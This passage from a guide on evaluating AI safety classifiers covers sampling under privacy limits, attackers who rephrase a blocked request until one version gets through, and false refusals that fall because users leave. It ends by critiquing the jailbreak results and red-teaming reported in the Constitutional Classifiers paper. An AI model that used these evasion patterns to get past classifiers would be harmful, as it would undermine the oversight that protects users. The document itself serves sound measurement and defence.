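### Privacy and users who react to blocks

Stratified estimation conflicts with privacy because most of the messages that reviewers read and label are harmless. In the worked example, they read 4,998 harmless unflagged messages to find two harmful ones. Some services promise not to retain messages or let staff read them, and others restrict who may review them. For its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and left out conversations with images or other media.

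The resulting estimate applies only to the users who can appear in the sample. If they send a share s of all harmful messages and recall on these is r, overall recall can be anywhere from

sr to sr + (1 − s).

If recall is 83% on the 70% of harmful messages that come from users who allow data collection, overall recall could be between 58% and 88%, because recall on the other 30% is unknown. More labels from the same users would not narrow this range. Attackers have a reason to opt out of data collection, so the true figure may well be in the lower part of the range. Removing names and addresses before review protects users, but it can also remove the detail that makes a threat recognisable.

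Live traffic also changes in response to the classifier. If an attacker sends six versions of a request and the classifier blocks only the first five, recall over the six messages is 83%, but the attacker still gets an answer. Grouping all versions of a request into one attempt would count this as a failure. It also prevents a few persistent users from dominating the estimate. Confidence intervals should treat each group as a unit.

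False refusals can also fall because users leave. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 340 messages a month from chemists, and half of the chemists stop using the service. If the rest continue as before, false refusals fall to about 170 although the classifier has not improved. An operator can also lose track of messages when it offers blocked users another route. ChatGPT lets users retry some blocked prompts on a less capable model, so the operator has to link the two requests to find out what happened.

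Running a classifier without acting on its verdicts avoids these reactions and gives a cleaner estimate of false positives. But it can't show how attackers would respond to being blocked, and for severe harms it is safe only if another safeguard stays active. An operator can compare results before and after blocking begins, and follow a fixed group of users to see who leaves.

### What a report should state

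The table lists what readers need to judge a result, with a claim from *Constitutional Classifiers* as the example. The claim is that the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, with a 0.38% increase in refusals on production traffic.

| What to state | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Corpora and their dates | 5,681 jailbreak attempts and 5,000 Claude.ai conversations; the description of the conversations gives no dates |
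| Sampling | Random for the conversations; attacks composed from known and new techniques, keeping those that worked on a model without safety training |
| Policy | Written lists of harmful and harmless content, which the paper publishes |
| Prevalence | Unknown for the conversations, which have no labels |
| Threshold and where it was set | Highest recall on the jailbreak dataset within set limits on false positives on WildChat and OR-Bench |
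| Overlap with training data | Attack techniques and text changes kept out of the training data |
| Results by corpus, with intervals | Separate results for traffic and three chemistry sets; intervals that treat examples as independent |
| Whether the whole stack was tested | Yes, the model with both classifiers |

This is better than most of the published results discussed so far, but three entries weaken the claim. If the jailbreak dataset used to set the thresholds included the held-out attempts, the 95% is slightly too high. The attempts also target only ten chemical-weapons questions. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the 5,681 attempts would give only as much information as about 98 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 0.6 to about 4 percentage points.

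The abstract of the paper in the last entry also reports more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to most of the prohibited questions. But the testers attacked an earlier prototype, which had a different policy and different classifiers and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with a policy closer to the prototype's had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, but the testers did not attack it.

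A fuller statement of the claim would read, "The model and both classifiers together refused over 95% of 5,681 composed jailbreak attempts on ten chemical-weapons questions. The classifiers added refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 unlabelled Claude.ai conversations and 3.4% of 1,000 conversations about chemistry. Human testers attacked only an earlier version, which refused about 44% of traffic."
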